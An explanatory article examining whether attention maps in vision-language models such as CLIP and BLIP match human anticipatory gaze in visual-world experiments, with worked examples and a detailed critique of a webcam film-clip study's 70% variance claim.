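# Transformer attention and anticipatory eye movements: whether they match, and whether attention explains a model's output

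## What visual-world experiments and attention weights measure

People who hear a sentence while looking at a picture tend to look at the things the sentence is about. Sometimes they look at an object before the speaker names it, which psychologists call an anticipatory look. Since the 1990s, psychologists have used these looks to study how people understand speech as they hear it. Vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images and text together, have a component called attention. It gives each part of an image a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, and researchers can draw these weights over the image as a heatmap, or attention map. Some groups have compared these maps with records of human gaze. Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* that the maps explained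 up to 70% of the "inter-participant variance" in gaze.

The comparison raises the questions of whether attention in these models resembles human looking and whether it explains the model's output. Attention maps and human gaze overlap in some studies, by an amount that depends on how the researchers measure both. This overlap doesn't establish that attention explains the output, because a map can highlight the right object while the output depends on something else.

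### The boy, the verb and the cake

A visual-world experiment records where people look in a scene while they hear language about it. In 1974, the psychologist R. M. Cooper played short stories to people who had pictures of common objects in front of them. He told them they could look wherever they liked, and they looked at the objects in the story. According to *Using the visual world paradigm to study language processing* (Huettig, Rommers and Meyer, 2011), more than 90% of looks at the critical objects came while the relevant word was being spoken or within 200 milliseconds (ms) of its end. Few psychologists took notice until Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues published a similar experiment in *Science* in 1995.

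The scene may be a drawing of a room or four separate objects on a screen. Some experimenters give instructions ("Pick up the candy"), while others ask people only to look and listen. They then divide the eye-movement recording into short windows, such as 100 ms, and calculate the share of trials on which people were looking at each object in each window.

The standard example of an anticipatory look comes from Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*. Twenty-four students at the University of York viewed sixteen clip-art scenes. One scene showed a boy on the floor with a birthday cake, a toy train set, a toy car and a balloon, and each student heard either "the boy will move the cake" or "the boy will eat the cake" with it. The cake is the target, the object the sentence names. The boy can move any of the four objects but can eat only the cake, so if listeners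 use the verb as soon as they hear it, they should look at the cake sooner after "eat" than after "move". They had about 700 ms to do this, from the start of the verb to the start of the noun.

The students also had to judge whether each sentence could apply to its picture. The answer was "no" only for sixteen filler scenes, whose sentences mentioned things that were not in the picture. Because this task might encourage guessing ahead, Altmann and Kamide repeated the experiment without it, using 24 new students, and told them they didn't need to pay particular attention to the sentences. In both experiments, they timed the first eye movement to the cake after the start of the verb.

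| | "eat" | "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (judgement task): trials with a first look at the target before the noun began | 54% | 38% |
| Experiment 1: average start of that first look | 85 ms before the noun | 127 ms after the noun began |
| Experiment 2 (no judgement): trials with a first look at the target before the noun began | 32% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: average start of that first look | 291 ms after the noun began | 536 ms after the noun began |

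The verb made a difference of 16 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 14 in Experiment 2, so the size of its effect barely changed with the task. But without the judgement, looks came several hundred milliseconds later, and the average first look at the cake came after the start of the word even when the verb was "eat". The abstract's summary, that looks preceded the noun in the "eat" condition, therefore fits only the averages of Experiment 1. Experiment 2 supports a weaker claim, that people looked at the target early on about a third of trials, and did so more often when the verb pointed to it. Altmann and Kamide also could not rule out that some listeners were still silently checking the sentences against the pictures, although the effect was the same size in the first and second halves of the session.

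As the "move" column shows, people in Experiment 1 looked early at the cake on 38% of trials even when the verb fitted everything in the scene, compared with 26% for the average distractor. The targets may have been more eye-catching, and they were certainly more expected. When fifty other people completed fragments such as "the boy will move the", they named the target about twice as often as any one distractor. A look at the cake is therefore weak evidence that people anticipated it from the verb. Better evidence is the difference in early looks between two sentences heard with the same picture, because the effect of the picture itself is the same in both. A comparison of attention with gaze on one picture and one sentence lacks this control.

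### From a word to an eye movement

Eyes move in jumps, called saccades, and rest between them in fixations. Rommers, Meyer and Huettig (2015), in *Verbal and nonverbal predictors of language-mediated anticipatory eye movements*, put the average time from the decision to the movement at about 200 ms, so an eye movement that begins 150 ms after the start of a word is usually too early to be a response to it. This delay makes the "eat" result in Experiment 1 more impressive. The average saccade to the cake began 228 ms after the verb ended, so listeners must have started to prepare it about 30 ms after the verb's end. With "move", the average saccade to the cake began 127 ms after the start of "cake", which was also too early to depend on hearing that word. It was presumably a response to the picture and the sentence so far. In Experiment 2, the averages of 291 and 536 ms leave enough time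 for a response to the noun.

Researchers allow for the delay in different ways. Rommers and colleagues opened their analysis window 200 ms after the sentence began and closed it when the critical word began. This excludes every look the word could have caused, but also some it could not have caused. Researchers who simulate gaze with computer models usually shift the model's curve 200 ms later. Either method is acceptable, but researchers who call looks anticipatory have to state which one they used.

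It is harder to establish what a look means. Nobody observes language processing directly, so each study needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how processing turns into eye movements. The intuitive one is that the more strongly a word or object is active in listeners' minds, the more often they look at it. In 1998, Paul Allopenna, James Magnuson and Michael Tanenhaus made this precise with TRACE, a computer model of speech recognition that computes how active each candidate word is as a spoken word unfolds. They used the activations for the four pictured objects to predict the share of looks each would receive. The predictions came close to what listeners did. On hearing "beaker", people looked early at a beetle as well as the beaker, and later, less often, at a speaker.

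Dennis Norris objected in 2005 that this described averages without offering a theory of behaviour. When the model predicts that two pictures are equally likely to draw a look, a real listener is looking at one of them, and the model doesn't predict which one or for how long. Magnuson (2025), in *TRACE-ing fixations in the Visual World Paradigm*, replies that a share of looks was always a statement about many trials. If at some moment the eyes are on the beaker in half of all trials and on the beetle in the other half, no one's eyes are flickering between the two. He also shows that picking fixations at random, in proportion to activation, reproduces the smooth curves once enough trials are averaged. The reply seems right as a defence of using averages, but it leaves open which mental quantity they track. Magnuson concedes that the meaning of fixation proportions remains ambiguous after decades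 of work.

Degen, Kursat and Leigh (2021), in *Seeing is believing*, tested one account of what looks measure. Their "Referential Belief" link holds that the share of looks at an object is proportional to how strongly listeners believe that the speaker means it. They showed 120 people instructions such as "Click on the boy that has three of Susan's apples" a few words at a time, and after each part asked them to click on the figure they thought was meant. After excluding 29 people for inaccuracy, they compared the clicks with the looks that Sun and Breheny had recorded in 2020 with the same displays. Clicks and looks correlated at r = .87 overall, with r = .57 before the instruction gave any useful information and r = .96 at the noun.

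That is good support, but Degen and colleagues have two reservations. An earlier test on other data had found almost no such correlation. Listeners also often looked at a pile of leftover objects in the middle of the display, which could never be the answer, because they were checking whether any apples remained in order to verify "all" or "some". *The role of production expectations in visual world paradigm linking hypotheses* also describes the evidence as "mixed support". The link covers only tasks in which people must pick an object. Altmann and Kamide's listeners did not have to pick one, so the r = .87 does not apply to their looks at the cake.

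Gaze depends on the picture and the task as well as the sentence. In the experiment by Rommers and colleagues, 81 Dutch speakers heard sentences such as "In 1969 Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon". When the display contained a moon, they looked at it seconds before the word. When it contained a tomato instead, they looked at the tomato more than at unrelated objects during the last second before "moon", apparently because it is round, though hardly any of them can have expected the sentence to mention a tomato. Early looks at the moon correlated with vocabulary and verbal fluency, while early looks at the tomato correlated with how much a person gained from arrow cues in a task without language. Salverda, Brown and Tanenhaus (2010), in *A goal-based perspective on eye movements in visual world studies*, stress the viewer's goals, which in natural tasks account for a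 remarkably high share of eye movements, including anticipatory ones. Huettig and colleagues add that seeing a picture can activate the object's name, so a listener may recognise a word earlier in these experiments than without the display.

Equipment also affects the measured timing of looks. When Degen and colleagues repeated the Sun and Breheny experiment over the internet, using participants' webcams as eye trackers, several effects appeared about 700 ms later than in the laboratory. That delay is as long as the time from verb to noun in Altmann and Kamide's sentences, so it could make an anticipatory look appear to follow the noun.

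### Patches, queries, keys and values

A vision-language model first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a common image encoder, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches (14 × 14), each 16 × 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. It also splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector.

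Attention is the step in which these vectors exchange information. It is the central operation of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The model multiplies each vector by three matrices whose numbers it acquired in training, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each position. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it may draw on. The better a key fits the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the update. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, the whole operation is

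softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of query and key, namely their dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and add up). Long vectors tend to give large scores: if the entries are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d removes that effect. Softmax then takes e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all positions, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. Multiplying them by V gives the weighted average of the values.

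In a small invented example, three patches show the cake, the train and the balloon, and the query comes from the word "eat". Here d is 4, so √d is 2, and the query is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Patch | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| Train | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
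| Balloon | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |

The powers add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. A heatmap of these weights looks like human anticipation, with two thirds of the weight on the cake after "eat". The output of the step is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (0, 10), or about (0.67, 1.15). The largest contribution to it, 0.90, comes from the balloon, which has the smallest weight but by far the largest value. An attention map doesn't show this because it includes only the weights, not the values.

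The weights also add up to 1 whatever the picture contains, so the map would have had a brightest patch even if none of the three keys had matched the query.

Allopenna and colleagues used the Luce choice rule to turn TRACE's activations into predicted looks. In its exponential form, this rule is the same function as the transformer's softmax, with an adjustable factor in place of 1/√d. The formula is a convenient way to turn scores into shares, and its use in both fields gives no reason to think that the shares measure the same thing.

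Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps of the same image for each query position, and these can differ a great deal. Anyone who presents a single attention map has picked a head or a layer, or has averaged over them. In later layers, the vector at the cake's position already contains information from other patches, so a high weight there need not mean that the pixels of the cake mattered.

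In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same sequence, such as the patches of one image. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as in the example with "eat".

### How CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA join image and text

Where a model combines image and text determines whether it can produce a map that changes with the sentence. Three openly available designs from 2021 to 2023 show the main options.

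CLIP, from OpenAI, uses separate encoders to turn an image and a text into one vector each, and its output is the similarity of the two vectors. OpenAI trained it to match a very large number of images with their captions. The image encoder can be a vision transformer or a ResNet, an older kind of network built on convolutions. Kewenig and colleagues use the ResNet versions as models without attention, although these versions do have one attention step at the very end, which pools the image into a vector. The transformer version supplies self-attention maps over the image patches. But the image encoder never receives the sentence, so its map for the boy's room is identical after "eat" and after "move". Such a map may still resemble gaze because it falls on conspicuous objects.

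Getting a map from CLIP that does depend on the words requires an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses a method that divides CLIP's similarity score among all pairs of a word and an image patch. Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative, which happens when a word and a patch do not go together. The study also relies on CLIP's text encoder, where each word draws only on the words before it, so the scores for "the boy will eat" are not affected by the later word "cake".

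BLIP, from Salesforce, also encodes the image with a vision transformer, but its text part contains cross-attention layers, in which each word supplies a query and the image patches supply keys and values. This yields a separate attention map for each word in every head and layer, which makes BLIP the most natural of the three to compare with a listener's gaze, and Kewenig and colleagues single it out for that reason. In BLIP's text encoder, however, each word's representation also depends on the words after it, so the map for "eat" in a complete sentence may already reflect "cake". To test anticipation, researchers must cut the sentence off before the noun or use BLIP's text decoder, which works strictly from left to right.

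LLaVA takes patch vectors from a CLIP image encoder, converts them to the format of word vectors and places them in the same sequence as the text. A language model then applies ordinary self-attention to the combined sequence, with no separate cross-attention. The attention weights from a word to the image positions can still be treated as a word-to-image map. These weights add up to less than 1 because the word also attends to earlier words, so researchers usually rescale them. The version with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 maps per word. LLaVA produces written answers rather than gaze patterns, and Shankar and colleagues regard how to derive gaze patterns from models of this type as a research question in itself.

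| Model | Where image and text meet | Attention maps over the image | Can the map change with the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer version) | Only in the final similarity score | Self-attention among patches | No |
| BLIP | In cross-attention layers of the text part | Self-attention among patches; cross-attention from each word | Yes, for cross-attention |
| LLaVA | In one sequence inside a language model | Self-attention in the image encoder; weights from each word to the image positions | Yes, inside the language model |

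### One gaze, many weights

A gaze heatmap, which shows how long people looked at each part of an image, is produced differently from an attention map, although the two can look almost the same. A person fixates one place at a time, and where they look next depends partly on what they have already seen, because only the centre of the visual field gives sharp detail. The heatmap looks smooth because it adds up many fixations, usually from many people. The figure of 54% for the cake is the share of trials on which a participant looked at it early. By contrast, the weight of 0.665 in the worked example comes from a single pass through one head, which drew on all three patches at once and at the same resolution. Kewenig and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that human attention has a more limited capacity, although it is unclear how many targets a person can track at the same time.

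The two measures also differ in timing. Eye movements unfold in real time and lag the speech that prompts them by about 200 ms. A transformer works token by token, and its layers run in an order that has no fixed relation to milliseconds. A researcher can match the attention map for "eat" with the looks that people make during and shortly after the word, but that alignment is the researcher's choice. Shankar and colleagues accept this coarser, word-level timing, reasoning that most gaze analyses anchor their time windows to words anyway.

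They also explain why a number computed inside a model should have anything to do with where people look, which other comparisons tend to assume without saying so. They argue that CLIP learns to recognise objects because this helps it tell right captions from wrong ones, and that in simple, static scenes gaze mostly follows the language. That seems reasonable for their materials, but it would be less so for a film, where movement and faces attract the eye whatever anyone is saying.

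An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Agreement with human gaze is evidence of plausibility, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. In the three-patch example, two thirds of the attention weight is on the cake, where a listener would look after "eat", but most of the output comes from the balloon.

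## The film-clip study that matched attention maps to webcam gaze

The 70% figure comes from a study in which people watched clips from two feature films at home while their webcams recorded where they looked. The researchers ran the same clips through CLIP and BLIP and compared the models' attention maps with the gaze recordings. Watching a film is closer to everyday viewing than looking at four drawings on a screen, but more things besides the dialogue can draw the viewer's gaze.

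The study has changed a good deal since its first version, *Evidence of Human-Like Visual-Linguistic Integration in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kewenig, Edwards and colleagues, 2023), which compared gaze with CLIP's attention only. The researchers reduced each map to its main clusters and calculated the Jaccard index, the area both maps cover divided by the area at least one covers. The average was 0.18. If the two regions are equally large, about 31% of each lies inside the other. To check whether this was more than chance, the researchers shuffled the pixels of the model's maps 1,000 times, and no shuffled set came near 0.18.

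Comparing against shuffled maps is an easy test to pass, because shuffling scatters a map's pixels over the whole frame, while real gaze and attention are both clustered. Two clustered maps that favour the same part of the screen will usually match each other better than a clustered map matches a shuffled one, whatever the film shows. A harder test would have compared the gaze for one clip with the attention map for another.

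An expanded version with more models appeared on the preprint server Research Square as *Multimodality and Attention Increase Alignment in Natural Language Prediction*. The current version, *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, adds BLIP's cross-attention and replaces the Jaccard index with correlations. The study still appears to be a preprint. Sciety, which collects public reviews of preprints, lists no review or journal publication for the Research Square version.

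### A word, a clip and a slider

The study used 100 six-second clips, half from *The Prestige* and half from *The Usual Suspects*. Each clip stopped just before a target word in the dialogue, a noun or verb such as "van", "ball" or "leave". Three groups of 200 people took part. One heard only the sound, one watched with sound, and one watched without sound, though the paper also gives the size of this last group as 100. Webcams recorded gaze in the two groups that saw the video.

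Participants first read the target word, then watched the clip and rated how relevant it was for predicting that word on a slider from 0 to 100. All 100 trials took about half an hour. The participants were 18 to 50 years old and fluent in English, and none had seen either film.

Kewenig and colleagues asked people for ratings instead of guesses because predicting the next word from six seconds of film is hard. In pilot studies, people's guesses often matched neither the real word nor the words the model ranked highest. People also usually guess one word without giving a probability, while a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A person's rating of a given word can be compared with the model's probability for that word.

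The researchers chose the clips partly by computer. CLIP captioned the frames of each candidate scene, and BERT, a text model, scored how similar the captions were to the target word. Half of each film's clips scored low, so that the set would include scenes where the picture is little help. CLIP therefore helped choose the clips for its own test. A scene counted as visually relevant if CLIP's captions contained something related to the word, which may favour CLIP over models that recognise other things. This selection can't directly produce a match with gaze, but it makes the 100 clips a less neutral sample than a random draw.

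### From attention weights to a heatmap

Turning a model's weights into something comparable with gaze took several steps. For BLIP's cross-attention, they were these:

1. For each frame, take the weights from every text token to every image patch, and average them over the tokens. This gives a grid of 24 × 24 numbers for each attention head.
2. Enlarge the grid to 1280 × 720 pixels, the size of the film frame.
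3. Average over the heads, keeping the layers apart.
4. Average over ten frames at a time. The films run at 25 frames per second, so each average covers 400 ms, and a clip yields 15 maps.
5. Keep only the highest values, apparently the top 15%.
6. Blur the map with a Gaussian filter, which spreads each value over its neighbourhood.
7. Divide by the total, so that the map adds up to 1.

CLIP's maps went through the same process, except for the averaging over tokens. The webcam software estimated gaze position 60 times a second, or up to 24 times per person in each 400 ms segment. Kewenig and colleagues turned these points into heatmaps, which they likewise blurred and scaled to sum to 1. They then correlated each participant's heatmap with the model's map for each of the 1,500 segments and averaged the results.

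The study uses Spearman's correlation, which ranks all 921,600 pixels in each map from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kewenig and colleagues preferred it because a few extreme values can't dominate it. But it counts every pixel equally, including those in the large part of the frame where hardly anyone looked. Once low values are removed and the rest is blurred, a pixel's rank in that area depends mainly on how close it is to one of the remaining bright regions. Two maps can therefore correlate when their bright regions are merely near each other.

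Enlarging the maps adds no detail either, even though they look smooth and detailed at full size. Each patch of BLIP's grid covers about 53 × 30 pixels of the film frame. The CLIP version in the study, ViT-B/32, divides a 224 × 224 image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so its map has only 49 values (7 × 7), each covering about 183 × 103 pixels of the frame.

Averaging over text tokens is a bigger problem for studying anticipation, because it merges BLIP's separate maps for each word into one. The method also seems to pair every frame with the dialogue of the whole scene. If so, the map for the first 400 ms can reflect words the listener hears several seconds later.

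Kewenig and colleagues chose 400 ms because it allows for the delay of eye movements and is close to the average duration of an English word. It also matches the timing of the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 ms after a word and is stronger when the word is unexpected. But averaging gaze over a window doesn't correct for the delay. If the eyes lag by 200 ms, half of the gaze in each segment is a response to the previous segment. This matters little while the picture stays the same, but for the first 200 ms after a cut, the gaze data reflect the previous shot.

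### Three more scores, and the middle of the screen

The current version adds three scores from research on saliency, the study of which parts of an image attract the eye.

- Similarity takes the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel and adds these up: Σ min(A, H), where A is the attention map and H the human heatmap. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps).
- Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) first standardises the attention map, by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. It then averages the result over the places where people looked: (1/n) Σ (A(xᵢ, yᵢ) − μ)/σ, for n fixations at positions (xᵢ, yᵢ). A score of 1 means that attention at these places was one standard deviation above the map's average.
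- Information gain compares the attention map with a baseline map B, which shows where people tend to look regardless of the image: (1/n) Σ [log₂(ε + A(xᵢ, yᵢ)) − log₂(ε + B(xᵢ, yᵢ))]. The tiny constant ε (10⁻²⁰) avoids the logarithm of zero. A positive score means that the attention map predicts the fixations better than the baseline does.

The baseline matters because of centre bias, people's tendency to look near the middle of an image whatever it shows. An attention map that is always brightest in the middle will match gaze to some extent on almost any film, even if the map is unrelated to the content. Kewenig and colleagues describe NSS as a control for this, but their formula doesn't control for it, because it uses the mean and standard deviation of the attention map itself. Subtracting the mean removes the map's overall brightness but still leaves the middle brighter than the edges.

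An invented example shows the difference. The screen is divided into nine equal squares, and for every image the attention map gives 0.6 to the middle square and 0.05 to each of the others. On one image, people make five fixations in the middle square and one in each of five outer squares. Over all images, half of the fixations fall in the middle square and the rest are spread evenly over the outer squares, so the baseline is 0.5 in the middle square and 0.0625 in each of the others.

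| Score | Result for the map that ignores the image | Does it correct for centre bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.61 | No |
| Similarity | 0.75 | No |
| NSS | 1.24 | No |
| Information gain | −0.03 bits | Yes |

This map looks like a good model of gaze on the first three scores, but it has no information gain. Information gain is therefore the score in this study that shows whether a match goes beyond a shared bias toward the middle.

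This score has its own weakness, because a single fixation on a pixel where the attention map is exactly zero can outweigh many good ones. The first logarithm is about −66 for such a pixel, compared with about −20 for a pixel in a perfectly even map of this size. Removing all low values from a map creates zeros, and whether any remain depends on how far the blur reaches, so the score can change with a processing choice that has little to do with the model.

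The confidence intervals for the three scores come from resampling the fixations within each segment 1,000 times. They therefore indicate how much a score might vary with other fixations on the same few frames, but not how much it would vary with other films.

### How well the maps matched gaze

The correlations with gaze were modest.

| Attention map | Does it depend on the dialogue? | Average correlation with gaze |
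|---|---|---|
| BLIP cross-attention (layer 9) | Yes | 0.27 |
| CLIP (layer 10) | No | 0.233 |
| BLIP vision-only | No | 0.142 |

Low correlations are partly expected, because a person has time for only one or two fixations in 400 ms. Each person's heatmap is little more than one or two blurred dots, so heatmaps from two people watching the same clip often differ. Kewenig and colleagues therefore also express the model's correlation as a share of the agreement among people, which gives much higher numbers.

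The most informative comparison is between the two BLIP maps, which come from the same model and the same frames. The correlation with gaze is nearly twice as high when the attention weights run from the dialogue to the image. This is the expected result if the dialogue directs both gaze and cross-attention to the same places. However, CLIP's map does almost as well as BLIP's cross-attention, so a map can reach a correlation close to 0.27 without any information about the dialogue. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that training on captions biases CLIP's image encoder towards things that people mention. This is plausible, but such a bias would not change from one sentence of dialogue to the next.

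The match also depends heavily on whether the thing the target word names is in the picture. An earlier version of the study gives the clip for "sunglasses" as an example. While the sunglasses were visible, the correlation between attention in CLIP's layer 9 and gaze rose as high as 0.22. After they disappeared, it fell as low as −0.27, meaning the model attended to places where people tended not to look. The correlation averaged about zero over the clip, although participants rated the clip as highly relevant to the word (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1).

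To see whether this held more widely, the researchers asked another 100 people to mark whether the referent was visible in 375 stills, one for each segment of the 25 clips with the highest relevance ratings. When the referent was not visible, the correlation between attention and gaze was on average 0.23 lower, a large drop about equal to CLIP's average correlation. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 37,500 answers describe only 375 correlations from 25 clips. The regression allowed for differences between the people who judged the stills but not for differences between clips.

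In the segments with negative correlations, people tended to look at the middle of the screen, while CLIP's weight lay more towards the edges. BLIP's cross-attention favoured the middle, as people did. For this analysis, Kewenig and colleagues defined the middle as a rectangle of 640 × 360 pixels. They describe this as half of all pixels, but it is a quarter. If they compared the total weight inside the rectangle with the total outside, an evenly spread map would count as peripheral, because three quarters of its weight would fall outside. The finding that people look more centrally than CLIP does can still stand, but CLIP may spread its weight widely without preferring the edges.

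If BLIP's cross-attention maps are more central than the others, some of their higher correlation with gaze could come from centre bias. The analysis covers only segments with negative correlations, so it doesn't settle this for the whole set, but a Spearman correlation can't rule out centre bias.

Kewenig and colleagues also tested whether the gaze match was linked to how well the model represents what is going on in the scene. For each segment, participants indicated whether they could identify objects, actions, people, the setting and displayed emotions. The researchers used these semantic ratings to calculate how similar each segment was to every other segment, and did the same with the model's internal vectors. The better the two sets of similarities agree for a segment, the more human-like the model's representation of it. They then correlated this agreement with the gaze match, separately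 for stretches in which the match was rising and those in which it was falling. A positive correlation would be hard to interpret, because a clear view of one large object makes a scene easier to categorise and also gives people and models an obvious place for their attention. Both measures could therefore rise together even if the attention contributed nothing to the representation.

### Anticipating a word or looking for it

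Looks during a clip are anticipatory by the usual definition, because each clip ends before the participant hears the target word. But the participants had read the word on the screen a few seconds earlier, so they had no need to anticipate it. Someone who has just read "van" and has to judge how relevant a clip is to that word will naturally look for a van.

In the film study, a look at the referent doesn't show whether a person worked out from the dialogue what was coming or was searching for a known object. Salverda and colleagues' point about goals applies with some force here, since the instructions gave people a reason to search. Altmann and Kamide's experiment would have had the same problem if they had shown their students the word "cake" before each picture. The students would presumably have looked early at the cake after "move" as well as after "eat", so the experiment could not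 have shown that they used the verb.

Kewenig and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version that people know the word ahead of time and are therefore more likely to look at relevant things, such as the referent. CLIP's image encoder doesn't have this information, which they offer as a reason why its correlation with gaze isn't higher. That is fair, but people's knowledge of the word also weakens the claim that their gaze reflects prediction. It also offers a simple explanation of the drop when the referent is absent, since people would look at the object they are searching for if it is there and otherwise drift back to the middle of the screen.

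The researchers could have collected the ratings by showing the word after the clip, together with the slider. Gaze during the clip would then have reflected only the film and the dialogue. Alternatively, they could have shown the same clip to different people with different words. Any difference in gaze between these groups would have to come from the word, which would show how much of the looking was search. The existing recordings can also show how much the dialogue moved the eyes, because one group watched with sound and another without it.

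The models' maps aren't anticipatory in the relevant sense either, because CLIP's don't depend on the dialogue and BLIP's are averaged over tokens, which removes the order of the words. The correlation of 0.27 therefore shows only some overlap between cross-attention and where people look in a film when they have a particular word in mind. To show anticipation, the study would have needed a map and a gaze record that both change at the word that makes the target predictable.

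### How precise is a webcam?

Laboratory eye trackers use infrared light and usually locate gaze to within one degree of visual angle. The film study used WebGazer, which estimates gaze from ordinary webcam images of the eyes. Kewenig and colleagues report a typical calibration accuracy of 100 to 150 pixels, or about 2 degrees, and a validation error below 1 degree, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. They also cite published WebGazer errors of 175 to 210 pixels under comparable conditions, and an average error of 4.17 degrees when its developers compared it with a commercial tracker.

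On a frame 720 pixels high, 200 pixels is more than a quarter of the height. A circle with that radius covers about 14% of the frame and could easily contain both a speaker's face and the glass in his hand. With an error of 125 pixels, the circle covers about 5% of the frame, still more than 30 of BLIP's patches.

The researchers sensibly calibrated the tracker three times per session, told people to sit 50 to 70 cm from the screen in good light, and discarded segments with too many missing samples or a median error above 2.5 degrees. They argue that coarse data are adequate because the comparison concerns regions of the frame. That argument is reasonable for the blurred heatmaps and the Spearman correlation, but it applies less well to NSS and information gain, which use the attention map's values at the exact coordinates of each fixation.

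Random error of this kind mostly lowers the correlation, so the true match between attention and gaze could be higher than 0.27. But some of the error may not be random. WebGazer uses regularised regression, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and the average here is probably near the middle of the screen. Poor tracking would then make gaze look more central than it was, which would raise the correlation for a model whose attention maps are also central. A delay of 700 ms, as in Degen and colleagues' webcam experiment, would also assign much of the gaze to the wrong segment, one or two too late.

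### The best layer and the width of the blur

BLIP and CLIP have 12 layers each, and the main correlations reported come from whichever layer matched gaze best. Picking the best of 12 results exaggerates the match somewhat, because the highest correlation is partly due to chance. Kewenig and colleagues expected layers 9 and 10 to do well because earlier studies of 12-layer language models had found that these layers predict human brain responses best. Those studies examined the content of layers in models that process text, so they are only indirect evidence about attention weights over images. Still, the peak fell where the researchers expected it in both models, and chance is unlikely to account for much of a correlation averaged over 1,500 segments. Choosing the layer on one film and testing it on the other would remove the doubt.

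The threshold is more suspect because it makes the models' maps more like gaze before the comparison starts. Kewenig and colleagues applied it only to the models because transformer attention spreads over the whole image while human gaze is concentrated. They are right about that difference, but in a nearly even attention map, the discarded 85% of the frame holds most of the weight. The remaining map shows only the model's highest weights, which may have contributed only a small part of the layer's output.

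They chose the width of the blur using only the human heatmaps, so as not to favour a match between people and models. They tried different widths and kept the one that best separated real gaze from a version with its values randomly scattered. This is better than choosing the width that gives the highest correlation. But a wide blur makes any two maps with bright regions in the same part of the frame more alike, and real gaze is again easy to tell apart from scattered values. The blur probably has less effect on the ranking of the models, since it was the same for all three sets of maps.

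## How much of human gaze the attention maps explain

The claim that attention explained up to 70% of the "inter-participant variance" rests on BLIP's cross-attention maps, whose average correlation with individual viewers' gaze was 0.27. Kewenig and colleagues compared this with the agreement among viewers, which they reported as 0.32. Whether 70% is right depends on how they calculated the 0.32. Their description can be read in two ways, and under one of them the maps explain about 23%.

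### From 0.27 to 70%

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 7% for a correlation of 0.27. Because the study correlates ranks, this is 7% of the variance in how a viewer's heatmap ranks the pixels of the frame, which only indirectly reflects how long the viewer looked at them.

Because the viewers' heatmaps differ from each other, no map could have reached a correlation of 1. To allow for this, the human ceiling measures the agreement among people, which was 0.32 for those who heard the dialogue and 0.21 for those who watched without sound. Kewenig and colleagues don't state their formula for gaze, but dividing each correlation by the ceiling and squaring the result gives values close to all three of their percentages.

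| Attention map | Correlation with gaze | Correlation squared | Human ceiling | Correlation ÷ ceiling | Squared | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP cross-attention | 0.27 | 7% | 0.32 | 0.84 | 71% | 70% |
| CLIP | 0.233 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 53% | 52% |
| BLIP vision-only | 0.142 | 2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 46% | 45% |

According to the abstract, the 70% applies "when the scene contained informative cues", but 0.27 is the average over all segments, including those without such cues.

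The ceiling of 0.21 in the last row also affects the comparison between BLIP's two maps. Kewenig and colleagues apparently compared the vision-only map with the gaze of people who heard no sound, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.142 reflects two sets of gaze recordings as well as two kinds of attention. The cross-attention score is 1.9 times the vision-only score, but only about 1.25 times as high when each score is divided by its ceiling.

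The two ceilings differ because people agreed more about where to look when they could hear the dialogue. This is some evidence that the dialogue guided their eyes, although the groups were different people with different webcams.

### One map for every viewer

"Inter-participant variance" normally means the differences between participants. An attention map can't explain those, because BLIP produces one map per frame, whoever is watching. If half the viewers look at a speaker's face and the other half at the glass in his hand, a map that highlights both fits the group well but doesn't show which viewers looked at the face. A model would need information about the viewers to predict that, such as where each of them was looking a moment earlier.

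A single map can only capture the spatial pattern that viewers share. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes ceilings of this kind as a way to separate variance due to the stimulus from variance due to noise or individual differences. The 70% is a share of the variance due to the stimulus. "Shared variance" would have been an accurate term for this in the abstract, but the wording there suggests variance due to noise or individual differences.

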